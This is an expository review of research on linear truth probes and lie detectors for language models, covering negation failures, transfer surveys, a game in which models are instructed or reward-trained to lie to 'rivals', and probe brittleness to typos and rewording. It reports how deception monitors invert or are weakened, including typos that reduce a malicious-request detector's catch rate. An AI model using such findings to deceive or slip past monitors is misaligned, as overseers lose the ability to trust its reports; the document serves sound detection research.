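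Negation also cannot expose every proxy for truth. The denial of a widely believed truth is false and widely disbelieved, so a probe that follows common belief would pass. Levinstein and Herrmann list several such proxies, including "true and verifiable" and "true and socially acceptable to assert", and argue that no labelled dataset can rule them all out. Someone building a dataset needs sentences that everyone would label the same way, so they have to leave out disputed ones such as "France is hexagonal", where truth and acceptance often differ.

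*Still No Lie Detector* also tested a method that needs no labels. Burns and colleagues (2022) had proposed training a probe on pairs made of a sentence and its negation. The two scores should add up to about 1 and be far apart. A probe that tracks truth can meet both requirements, but so can one that detects the word "not". In layer 60, the probe's average score was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 55 per cent. The method included a normalisation step to hide the grammatical difference, but it didn't help here. *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?* reports that a different lie-detection probe was also biased to respond to negations.

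Levinstein and Herrmann chose this test but had not built the original probe. Its builders, Azaria and Mitchell, cooperated, and Levinstein and Herrmann thank them in the journal version for access to their code and datasets. Levinstein and Herrmann had less room to look for failures because they negated existing sentences instead of writing new ones, although they negated only some of the sentences in each topic.

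### Was the probe at fault, or the model?

A defender of the probe could reply that the model may not have computed whether the negated sentences were true. Even a probe that perfectly tracked the model's internal estimate of truth would then fail on them. The choice of layers gives this reply some weight, since Levinstein and Herrmann read activations towards the end of the network, where Azaria and Mitchell had found accuracy to be lower than in the middle.

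Marks and Tegmark's study from that October was partly an answer to this criticism. They read earlier layers and used sentences simple enough that the models very probably understood them. Their datasets included the city and Spanish sentences, negated versions of these, statements joined by "and" or "or", and comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They trained probes on one or two of these datasets at a time and tested them on all the others.

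Adding negated city sentences to the training data improved transfer, mainly to negated Spanish sentences. More surprisingly, probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences classified Spanish translations with more than 95 per cent accuracy, in both the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models and with every probing method. A probe trained only on "larger than" sentences could succeed by detecting whether the first number is bigger, but the "smaller than" sentences reverse that rule. It is hard to think of a feature specific to number comparisons that would also identify correct Spanish translations. The probes may still have detected a more general property other than truth, such as the probability the model assigns to the text.

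How well truth and its proxies separate depends on the model and the layer. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true city sentences was roughly opposite to the direction for their negations. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and later still they lined up. The false-to-true directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences were opposite in the 13-billion model but the same in the 70-billion one. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models first compute something like association and then build a more abstract notion on top of it. If so, a probe trained on the same sentences could detect association at one layer and something closer to truth at another.

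More accurate probes did not always have a larger effect on the model's judgments. Adding negated sentences about cities to the training data raised the difference-of-means direction's effect on the 13-billion-parameter model's judgments of false statements from .77 to .85. Adding "smaller than" sentences made the probe more accurate but lowered this effect from .71 to .26.

### Two directions instead of one

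Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negations with a simple model of the activations. They took six topics, paired every sentence with its negation, and approximated the activations of each sentence as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average for the sentence's dataset, τ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

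If all the training sentences are affirmative, p is always 1 and the two directions appear only as their sum. The difference-of-means method then recovers t_G + t_P (up to a factor of 2), and no number of further affirmative sentences can pull them apart. On a negated sentence, measured from the average of its dataset, this probe gives the score

τ(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = τ(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If t_G and t_P are equally long, a negated sentence scores zero whether it is true or false. If t_P is longer, the probe ranks negated sentences backwards. Suppose t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 1.2). A true negated sentence lies at (1, −1.2) and the probe's direction is (1, 1.2), so the sentence scores 1 − 1.44 = −0.44, which counts as false. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes were not linear, so the formula applies to them only loosely, but it shows how a probe could do worse than chance without ignoring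 "not".

Equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences make the t_P terms cancel, leaving t_G. This may also explain why adding negated sentences helped Levinstein and Herrmann so little. They added 550 negated company sentences to about 16,000 others, so only about 3 per cent of the training data was negated.

In LLaMA-3-8B, t_G separated true from false sentences, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. When Bürger and colleagues held out a whole topic, the AUROC of t_P was close to 1 on affirmative sentences and close to 0 on negated ones, as their account predicts. Ordinary logistic regression trained on data that included negations was 95 per cent accurate on unseen topics, about the same as the method they built on t_G. Their method did better than logistic regression on sentences joined by "and" or "or", and it lost only a few percentage points on German translations.

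They then tested their method on lies told in role-play, such as an estate agent's denial of a termite problem. It classified the replies with 94 per cent accuracy, against 79 per cent for logistic regression. The test counted only 104 replies, the unambiguous ones among 208 that one author sorted by hand. Each scenario had two versions, only one of which gave the model a reason to lie. Most of the lies presumably came from that version, so a probe that responded to the prompt rather than to the lie could also have scored well.

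Bürger and colleagues also removed both directions from the training activations and fitted a new probe to the remainder. It could still tell true sentences about cities from false ones but failed on other topics. The activations evidently contain features that correlate with truth in only one topic. Azaria and Mitchell's change of topic was a good test for such proxies, though it could not expose association.

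Levinstein and Herrmann predicted that adding more negations would produce better probes without settling whether those probes would fail on the next kind of sentence. That concern still applies to the account from Bürger and colleagues, who say that truth needs at least two dimensions and that other types of statement may reveal more. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) later applied Azaria and Mitchell's classifier to sentences rewritten in several ways other than negation.

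### Does a correlate count as information about truth?

Yetman argues that a correlate of truth still carries information about truth, but this only requires the mutual information between the two, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, to be greater than zero. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes meet this requirement. If the layer-56 probe's errors fall equally on true and false sentences, its verdict carries about 0.32 bits about the truth of an affirmative fact, where 1 bit would settle the question. For negated facts, the probe is wrong 63 per cent of the time, but its verdict still carries about 0.05 bits because reversing its answers would make most of them correct. For an equal mixture of affirmative and negated facts, the figure is about 0.03 bits.

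Levinstein and Herrmann could accept all of this. They imagine someone whose uncle is systematically wrong about share prices. Reversing his advice gives good forecasts, but those forecasts are not what he believes. They hold that a probe's output reflects a model's beliefs only if the model also uses the information it detects in the right way.

Yetman also requires more than information. On his account, a state represents a feature if the system can exploit the information the state carries, if doing so enables behaviour that withstands small changes in conditions, and if the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. A state that stops tracking truth whenever "not" appears looks like a weak candidate, though Yetman does not require accuracy everywhere. He gives the example of a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly, which is still useful to a driver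 who stays on the highways. The affirmative probe might likewise be good enough for a user who only encounters affirmative sentences.

### A survey of transfer between 18 datasets

A 2024 survey, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, compared many more combinations, using eight methods to fit linear probes on 18 datasets and ten layers of Llama-2-13b-chat. It tested each of the resulting 1,440 or so probes on every dataset and measured recovered accuracy, which is the probe's accuracy divided by that of the best probe trained on the target dataset. For example, if the best such probe gets 95 per cent and a transferred one gets 76 per cent, recovered accuracy is 80 per cent.

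Among probes from layer 13 onwards, 36 per cent recovered more than 80 per cent of the accuracy. This figure excludes probes from the early layers, which did poorly. The best probe, a difference-of-means probe trained to classify encyclopedia entries by topic, recovered 92.8 per cent on average. The survey treats these results as evidence that the model has a single general notion of truth.

The measure can make a poor probe look good when a dataset is hard. If the best trained probe gets only 62 per cent on a two-way question, random guessing recovers 81 per cent of that accuracy. When commenters raised a similar worry, the survey's author replied that the reference accuracies had looked sensible but were not in the report.

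Thirteen of the 18 datasets consist of questions with right and wrong answers, for example about the sentiment of a review. They differ widely in subject and format, but the right answer will often also be the more plausible continuation. Three of the other five could expose an association probe, because they pool the city, Spanish and number sentences with their negations or opposites, and such a probe would be right on them only about half the time. However, the 80 per cent appears to be an average over datasets, so a probe that recovered 51 per cent on these three and 90 per cent on the other fifteen would average about 83 per cent and still count as a success.

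The survey separately checked the role of text probability using TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose wrong answers include common misconceptions. Of the probes that recovered more than 80 per cent, 94.6 per cent appeared to measure something beyond likelihood, though many did worse than prompting the model. In a comment on the survey, Marks recommended negated sentences as a further check, since truth and probability are negatively correlated in them. The survey's author agreed that this would separate truth from likelihood but doubted that it would separate truth from what people think, a limit Levinstein and Herrmann had pointed out a year earlier.

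### Truth directions in 2025 and 2026

*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment with the same sentences and models and found only minor deviations from the original results. *LUMOS* (October 2026) still uses their method to measure a model's knowledge, by scoring each answer to a multiple-choice question and picking the highest-scoring one.

The idea that truth has a single direction has held up less well. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) explores multidimensional representations of facts. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that existing probes rest on three flawed assumptions, and they propose a probe with more than two classes. Cheang and colleagues give a new rival explanation in the title of a paper listed in the references of *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free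 Subspace* (2026), which is that internal states "mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness". Testing this explanation would require new examples that separate recall from truthfulness, perhaps falsehoods that the model has read many times.

Researchers have begun to use truth probes to measure what models represent as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked whether a model that plays Darwin comes to represent Darwin's false beliefs as true. They trained linear probes on 800 true and 800 false sentences from Marks and Tegmark's data. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to answer in character shifted the probe scores of statements such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false sentence scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They concluded that role-play of this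 kind changes what the model says much more than what it represents as true.

This conclusion depends on what the probe measures. Sturgeon and colleagues concede in a footnote that it may track coherence or likelihood, and they rely on Marks and Tegmark's transfer results for reassurance. They also found that a kind of fine-tuning that makes models broadly misaligned moved the truth direction. The new direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the old one, an angle of roughly 55 degrees. They therefore retrained the probe for each fine-tuned model, but the original probe gave equal or larger shifts. A probe that transfers between datasets in one model may not suit that model after further training.

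## A game in which truth and the expected answer coincide in training

Inserting "not" revealed a flaw in earlier truth probes because it separated truth from association. Sometimes the training conditions guarantee that truth and a proxy agree on every example. Jayabahu (2026) built a game with this property in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a single-author preprint from September. A truth probe fitted while the model is honest ranks nearly every case backwards once the model lies. A probe fitted differently can still read the truth from the same activations, so the first probe's failure doesn't show that the model has learned to hide it.

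### The game and its labels

The system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an "access flag" is set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, using a code that changes on every trial. Here are two trials that differ only in the word "ally" or "rival":

| | Ally trial | Rival trial |
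|---|---|---|
| Code in the prompt | L means 0, K means 1 | L means 0, K means 1 |
| *truth*: the secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| *action*: the answer the task prescribes | 1 | 0 |
| Letter the model should output | K | L |
| *token*: 0 if that letter comes first alphabetically, 1 if second | 0 | 1 |

These labels depend only on the task, so they stay the same even if the model breaks the rules. Another label, *emitted*, records what the model answers. Without the code, the model would output the digit itself, and *token* would always equal *action*. With random letters, *token* varies independently of the other two task labels even if every speaker is an ally.

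Jayabahu got models to lie in two ways. Some received a system prompt with instructions to deceive rivals. Others were trained with reinforcement learning, earning 1 point for a truthful answer to an ally (and losing 1 for a false one) and 1.5 points for a false answer to a rival (and losing 2 for a truthful one).

The probes are logistic regressions on the activations at the last position of the prompt, just before the model answers. An ally-fitted probe is trained only on ally trials, and a mixed-fitted probe is trained on both ally and rival trials. Both are tested on held-out rival trials.

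### Why the two probes are one

On every ally trial, the prescribed answer is the secret bit. Fitting a truth probe on these trials therefore uses the same activations and labels as fitting a prescribed-answer probe, and produces the same weights. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels "perfect aliasing".

On rival trials, *action* = 1 − *truth*. Swapping the labels makes every correctly ranked pair of trials a wrongly ranked one and vice versa, while ties count as half either way. For a single ally-fitted probe scored on rival trials, it follows that

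AUROC(*truth*) + AUROC(*action*) = 1

Suppose the probe scores two rival trials with a true bit of 1 at 0.2 and 0.4, and two with a true bit of 0 at 0.3 and 0.7. It ranks only one of the four pairs correctly for truth (0.4 above 0.3), so its AUROC for truth is 0.25. Its AUROC for the prescribed answer is 0.75. Jayabahu confirmed the identity to within rounding error at 751 combinations of model and layer, but this only checks the code, because the identity follows from the labels alone.

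More ally data cannot show whether the probe follows the truth or the prescribed answer, because the two match in every ally trial. The share d of discriminating examples in the earlier severity calculation is therefore zero. A probe that perfectly follows the prescribed answer gets every ally trial right, so even a perfect score has zero severity against that explanation. New topics, languages and writing styles don't help as long as the model's task is to tell the truth.

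If two labels agree on a share p of trials, a tester who needs at least n trials where they differ must collect about n/(1 − p) trials. For n = 25, Jayabahu's formula gives 100 trials if p is 0.75, 500 if it is 0.95 and 2,500 if it is 0.99. If p is 1, the labels never differ, so no number of trials is enough.

Ally trials can still eliminate other rivals. The random letters separate *truth* from *token*. Any ally trial on which the model makes a mistake separates *truth* from *emitted*, though a model that plays well rarely makes mistakes.

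### What the probes scored

The table gives AUROCs for truth at each model's final layer, on about 150 held-out rival trials per run. Jayabahu did not keep the exact counts, so the scores have no confidence intervals.

| Model | Lies to rivals (%) | Ally-fitted | Mixed-fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained, mean of three runs | 100 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100 | 0.056 | 1.000 |
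| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6 | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7 | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7 | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained, constant answer | 46.5 | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, reward-trained, constant answer | 53.5 | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The models in the last two rows never learned to reverse the bit. One always answers "1" to rivals and the other always answers "0", so each gives a false answer about half the time. The prescribed answer is still the opposite of the truth, so a probe that followed it would score near 0. A probe that followed the model's actual answer should score about 0.5, because that answer never varies. The scores of 0.815 and 0.969 are closer to what we would expect from a probe that follows truth.

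Under perfect aliasing, then, a probe may or may not invert (score below 0.5), and one cannot predict which from ally trials. The two reward-trained Llama models started from the same weights and learned the same task, with training that differed only in step size and batch size, yet their probes scored 0.056 and 0.815. A plausible explanation is that once a model has learned to lie on cue, its late layers hold the answer it is about to give, and the probe reads that. Scoring the same ally-fitted probe against *action* and *emitted* on trials where the model errs might confirm this, but Jayabahu did not run that comparison.

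The pattern across layers fits this explanation. In all three Gemma runs, the ally-fitted probe ranked rival trials correctly up to layer 16. In the run Jayabahu describes most fully, that probe's AUROC on these trials had fallen to 0.008 by layer 27 and was zero from layer 29 to the last layer, 42. The mixed-fitted probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there.

How often a model lies does not reliably predict whether its probe will invert. While Llama was learning the game, the final-layer probe scored 1.000 even when the model lied to rivals 53 per cent of the time. In three training runs, the score began to fall only after the lying rate had passed 90 per cent. But the instructed Gemma in the table lied less often than that, and its probe inverted almost completely.

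### Reading a score below chance

If activations contained nothing related to truth, a probe's AUROC would be about 0.5. An AUROC of 0.006 means the ranking is almost perfectly reversed, and changing the sign of every score would raise it to 0.994. This is strong evidence that the activations contain something related to truth, though it doesn't identify what.

Jayabahu cites two earlier studies that reported AUROCs of 0.376 and 0.374 for deception probes, but does not claim that perfect aliasing caused either result. The 0.376 is an average over four models with a standard deviation of 0.261, so some of the probes could easily have been inverted while others worked.

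Other truth probes have inverted far more completely. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes that were almost perfect on affirmative sentences had AUROCs near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested existing probes on a conflict between truth and obedience. They asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets, then scored the activations for "(13)", which is true but disobeys the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but obeys it. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's city and Spanish sentences had an AUROC of 0.07. The other existing probes also scored below chance, except one that scored 0.956 here but exactly 0 on another of the team's tests.

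Honest models usually follow instructions and tell the truth at the same time, so training data in which obedience and truth agree is easy to collect. The low scores suggest that something like Jayabahu's problem affects probes that researchers use, although the bracket test also uses unusual text.

### Frozen and refitted probes

To study how a model's representation of truth changes with its prompt or further training, researchers can fit a new probe for each condition or fit one probe and apply it, frozen, to all of them. Jayabahu compared these approaches on Llama-3.1-8B, using one system prompt as the reference and 14 variants that told the model to deceive rivals in different words and with different force. The model's weights stayed the same throughout.

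Probes fitted anew on ally trials for each prompt variant had AUROCs on rival trials ranging from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings had made the model reverse its representation of truth. The frozen probe, fitted under the reference prompt, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 and never inverted. On the variant where the two probes differed most, both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986.

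A tester with only ally trials would have had no reason to prefer either probe. The activations varied with the wording, but most of the apparent reversal came from fitting a different probe each time. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found a similar sensitivity across about 2,000 deception probes, where the system prompts used in fitting explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance.

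Refitted probes could score very differently even when the prompts produced similar rates of lying. Two of the prompts produced lying rates of 80.3 and 80.5 per cent, but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Across all pairs of prompts with similar lying rates, the median gap in score was 0.335 for refitted probes and 0.025 for the frozen one.

A frozen probe can also mislead. Jayabahu applied a mixed-fitted probe from the original game, without refitting it, to a version in which the model had to work out the bit. Its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000. A frozen probe tests only whether the old direction still works, so refitting is needed to test whether any direction does.

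### Does separating the labels explain the difference?

Besides having separated labels, the mixed-fitted probes learned from 700 trials instead of about 350, and half of the 700 were rival trials labelled with the truth. Jayabahu did not compare training sets of equal size, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Jayabahu claims only that a linear probe can still recover the bit. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain an AUROC of 0.006, though, since it should push a probe towards 0.5 rather than reverse nearly every pair.

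Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, kept the size of the training set fixed and changed only the correlation between the label and its proxy. One task was to tell surgeons' biographies from nurses', with the person's gender as the proxy. When gender and occupation agreed in 90 per cent of 2,000 training examples, many probes were nearly perfect on similar data. Klein then changed only the pronouns, gendered nouns and first names in a biography. In probes of statistically equivalent accuracy, this moved the occupation score by 9 to 42 per cent of the gap between surgeons and nurses. When the labels agreed only half the time, the average shift among the most accurate probes was at most about 8 per cent. Probes can therefore rely on a proxy that agrees imperfectly with the label, and separating the two in training reduces this reliance without extra data.

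Another objection is that the mixed-fitted probe may read a copy of the secret bit, since the prompt states it. Jayabahu addresses this with a version that leaves the bit unstated. For example, a prompt might say that one queue holds 74 items and another 21, and that the bit is 1 if the first holds fewer. The direction of the comparison varies, so the answer depends on both the rule and the position of the larger number. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed-fitted probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, which is hard to explain as copying. However, in one run of this test the model lied to rivals only 54.5 per cent of the time and gave allies the wrong answer on about a quarter of trials. Three attempts to use reward to train a model to lie selectively about an unstated bit failed.

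Adding rival trials rules out the prescribed answer as a rival to truth, but other rivals can remain. In one control, Jayabahu fitted a probe only on trials where "more than" was the rule, so the bit always matched whether the first number was larger. When the rule flipped, the probe's AUROC at layers 16 and 20 was exactly 0. Another possible rival is the model's own judgement of an answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separates this from truth by comparing correct answers that the model judges wrong with wrong answers that it judges correct. A probe that tracks truth should rank the correct answers higher, while one that tracks the model's judgement should rank them lower. Lu concludes that the model's judgement is a substantial source of ambiguity in probes that transfer between subjects.

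A perfect AUROC also does not show that the model uses the information. Jayabahu added each probe's direction to an instructed Gemma's activations at layer 32 and counted truthful answers to rivals when the true bit was 1. As the strength and sign of the addition varied, the rate of truthful answers ranged from 16 to 93 per cent with the ally-fitted direction, but only from 37 to 52 per cent with the mixed-fitted direction, which detected the truth better. In the reward-trained Gemma, the mixed-fitted direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

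Jayabahu also tried deleting the direction. The model's behaviour didn't change, but a new probe could still recover the bit perfectly from what remained, so the deletion doesn't show whether the model uses the information. A feature realist therefore still can't tell whether the probe has found the model's own representation of truth. The experiment is more useful to someone who took the score of 0.006 as proof that the information was gone.

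### Testing without labelled lies

Jayabahu recommends fitting truth probes on honest and deceptive contexts together whenever labelled deceptive examples exist. Researchers comparing conditions should report results for both frozen and refitted probes, with their uncertainty. They should also vary the output symbol independently of the answer and report how often the model lies for each value of the true bit. Reporting these rates separately would reveal a model that gives every rival the same answer.

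If nobody has yet caught a model lying, there may be no labelled lies to train a monitor on. Jayabahu's results don't show how to identify a truth probe in that case, but other work suggests partial remedies. The easiest is to read an earlier layer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. They fitted probes only on Alice's prompts and recognised that these probes could be following either the correct answer or the model's output. On Bob's prompts, probes in the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer, while those in later layers were less predictable.

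They therefore propose using the earliest layer whose AUROC margin above 0.5 on the training distribution is at least 95 per cent of the best layer's margin. This rule needs no labels from Bob's prompts. Jayabahu's ally-fitted probes also worked in earlier layers, so two quite different setups support the advice, but a tester cannot check that it holds for a new model.

Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector from the outputs of probes at every layer. It learned the usual pattern of outputs on Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new case departed from that pattern. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, without any labelled examples of untruthful behaviour. Such a detector can flag unusual behaviour in the model, but it doesn't give the true answer.

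If unlabelled examples of the new context are available, a tester can look for the ones most worth labelling. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) propose training several classifiers to fit the labelled data while keeping their predictions on the unlabelled data as close to statistically independent as possible. The tester then labels a few examples on which the classifiers disagree and keeps the classifier that does best. In image and text tasks where a proxy matched the label perfectly in training, this method benefited more from 4 new labels than two standard methods did from 128.

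They did not test the method on Jayabahu's game. The unlabelled data there would need to include both kinds of trial, because on rival trials alone truth and the prescribed answer are always opposite, and so not independent. In an equal mixture they agree half the time, so they are independent. A single rival trial with a known bit would then be enough to choose between two perfect probes.

A tester can also construct discriminating examples without waiting for the model to lie. Von Klinski and colleagues told a model always to give the factually wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. They then inserted both the right and the wrong answer as its reply and labelled each by whether it was true. The true answer disobeyed the instruction and was the less likely text, so these examples separated truth from both obedience and likelihood. A probe trained on them along with ordinary true and false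 statements had an AUROC of 1.000 on the bracket test. Von Klinski's team acknowledge that this result was expected, because they had designed the training data to remove this weakness.

They also had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, and inserted true and false answers under the same character's prompt. Their probe scored 0.976 on Llama, better than any earlier probe. But results from a different detector, which asks the model whether it has just lied, show that a detector can do well on tests for known proxies and still fail on another test. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, it was nearly perfect on tests for obedience, text likelihood and agreement with a character's beliefs, yet its AUROC on the role-play answers was 0.171.

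## Truth probes on sentences ever less like ordinary text

Probe builders often describe a held-out test by how little its data resemble the training data, as though success counted for more when the data differ more. In October 2025, Patrick Haller and four colleagues at Meta and the University of Zurich measured this kind of difference numerically. For *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, they rewrote true and false statements to look less and less like ordinary text, and measured how well probes could still separate true from false.

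### Measuring unfamiliarity

Their scale is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens))

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The perplexity would also be 4 if the model gave each token a probability of one in four. If a typo in the last word cuts its probability to 0.001, the product drops to 1/8,000 and the perplexity rises to 20.

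A model should predict text well if the text resembles its training data, so Haller and colleagues took high perplexity as a sign that a statement was unlike the training data. They checked this on OLMo, a family of models with public training data, by counting how often six-token sequences from the statements occurred in those data. Across the rewritten versions of one dataset, the logarithm of the average count correlated with perplexity at −.69. The two measures therefore share about half their variation, so perplexity is a usable but rough measure of how unlike the training data a statement is.

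Some of the rewriting just added noise, either one to five random typos per statement or stray punctuation marks at intervals ranging from 25 characters to 5. The team also negated statements, put them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and used a translation model to turn them into French and Spanish. They started from Azaria and Mitchell's True-False statements and three sets of questions, including MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, with each question paired with a right or wrong answer. They fitted more than 2,000 probes across ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

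### A new probe for each rewriting

Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on every rewritten dataset and tested it on other statements from the same dataset, whereas Levinstein and Herrmann had trained a probe on one kind of sentence and applied it to another. If Haller and colleagues' test statements were full of stray commas, so were the training statements. A low score therefore means that true and false statements of that kind are hard to separate in the model's activations, at least at the final token and in the layer that had worked best on the original wording, and not that a probe failed to transfer.

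For Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe, Azaria and Mitchell's nonlinear probe, and a method without a probe all reached AUROCs of at least 0.96 on the original True-False statements. The third method uses a prompt with six worked examples and a question about whether the statement is correct, then compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two possible answers. With all three methods, AUROC tended to fall as perplexity rose.

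To summarise the decline, the team plotted each version of a dataset as a point, with its average perplexity on one axis and its AUROC on the other, and fitted a straight line. Suppose three versions have perplexities of 20, 40 and 60 and AUROCs of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75. The line then falls by 0.005 for each unit of perplexity. These are the slopes for the nonlinear probe in five of the ten models:

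| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −0.54 | −0.66 | −1.66 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 |

The main text and the appendix swap the two probes' slopes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama on True-False. The linear probe's slope is −0.43 in the main text and −0.46 in the appendix. This difference is smaller than either standard error (0.07 and 0.08), so the swap hardly matters.

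A slope of −1.76 is harder to interpret. The paper calls its slopes standardized, which normally means that both quantities are measured in standard deviations. With a single predictor, such a slope equals the correlation and can't go below −1. The slopes here go as low as −5.30, so the team must have used some other scaling, which they don't explain. The sign of a slope is informative, and the order of the models may be too, but no one can convert −1.76 into a loss of AUROC.

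A flat slope is also ambiguous, because the probe may be robust or may have been near chance from the start. The team left the smallest Llama out of a comparison of model sizes because its AUROC started at 0.59 and had little room to fall. For the linear probe, the smaller Gemma has a slope and standard error of exactly zero on all four datasets, which a probe stuck at chance would also produce.

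Comparisons between subjects are also difficult because the slope depends on the perplexity of the original questions. World history and sociology questions from MMLU started with similar AUROCs, 0.83 and 0.80, but had slopes of −2.04 and −0.57. Haller and colleagues infer that the model has learned sociology more robustly. But the original history questions had a perplexity of 8.5, compared with 16 for sociology. If some noise doubled the perplexity and lowered AUROC by 0.1 in both subjects, the unscaled slope would be −0.012 for history and −0.006 for sociology. History would then look half as robust despite the same drop in AUROC.

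Two of the rewritings did not follow the line at all. Translation lowered the AUROC of the 8-billion-parameter Llama's probes on True-False statements a good deal without measurably raising perplexity. A model trained on French can predict fluent French sentences well, so translating a statement into French need not raise its perplexity.

Negation changed neither perplexity nor AUROC. The team concludes that the representation is robust to negation and that Levinstein and Herrmann had found a fault in the trained probe, not in the model. The first conclusion is too strong, because a new probe trained only on negated sentences could learn to use association with the sign reversed and score as well as before. Retraining therefore prevents the test from detecting reliance on association, the proxy that adding "not" had exposed in a frozen probe.

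### Did the model still understand the sentence?

AUROC could fall for at least two reasons. The model may have learned the fact but encode its truth in a way that depends on the wording, which is the explanation Haller and colleagues favour. Or the model may no longer capture the sentence's meaning, so its activations contain no truth signal for a probe to detect. In that case, the experiment measures the model's comprehension rather than how it represents truth.

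In one check, the team kept only the MMLU questions that the 8-billion-parameter Llama answered correctly in a standard benchmark run. AUROCs were higher on these questions, but the decline was no gentler, with a slope of −0.67 against −0.53 for the full set. This rules out the explanation that the decline comes from questions the model could never answer. It doesn't rule out a loss of understanding, because the model answered the questions in their original wording and may not have understood them once they were altered, for example by adding a stray mark after every fifth character.

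Other studies make such a loss plausible. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) altered the wording of questions from three benchmarks and found that five of seven models were most accurate on the unaltered prompts. Random changes lowered the accuracy of GPT-5-nano by 6.87 per cent. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell after changes irrelevant to the task, such as replacing a dollar sign with a lira sign in a question about prices.

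The third method in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* offers some evidence, because it asks the model directly whether the rewritten statement is true. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama on True-False, these answers deteriorated faster than the probes did, with a slope of −0.64, as we would expect if the model were losing the meaning. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the nonlinear probe deteriorated faster, with a slope of −1.53 compared with −0.37 for the direct question. On MMLU, the slopes were −5.30 and −0.92. If slopes are comparable between methods, the larger model could often still judge statements that its probe misclassified.

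Part of the reason may be the token position at which the probes read activations. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, studied a frozen probe that detects malicious requests from the last token of a user's message. A typo rotated the activations at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but about ten tokens later less than 15 per cent of the effect remained. They then added about three ordinary slips to each message, most of them near its end. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the probe caught 85.4 per cent of malicious requests, down from 97.4 per cent without the added slips. When they appended a short fixed text to the message and read the activations from that text instead, the loss shrank from 12.0 percentage points to 0.6.

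Misunderstanding can't explain most of that loss. A language model judged that the message's intent survived in 94.6 per cent of the pairs that David and colleagues gave it. Haller's probes also read the final token, whereas the direct question puts a dozen or more tokens between the statement and the model's answer. Some of the decline that the paper attributes to brittle knowledge may therefore be a local disturbance that disappears a few words later. Retraining the probes would remove only part of the decline. When David and colleagues trained their probe on text with typos, it still lost 3.7 points.

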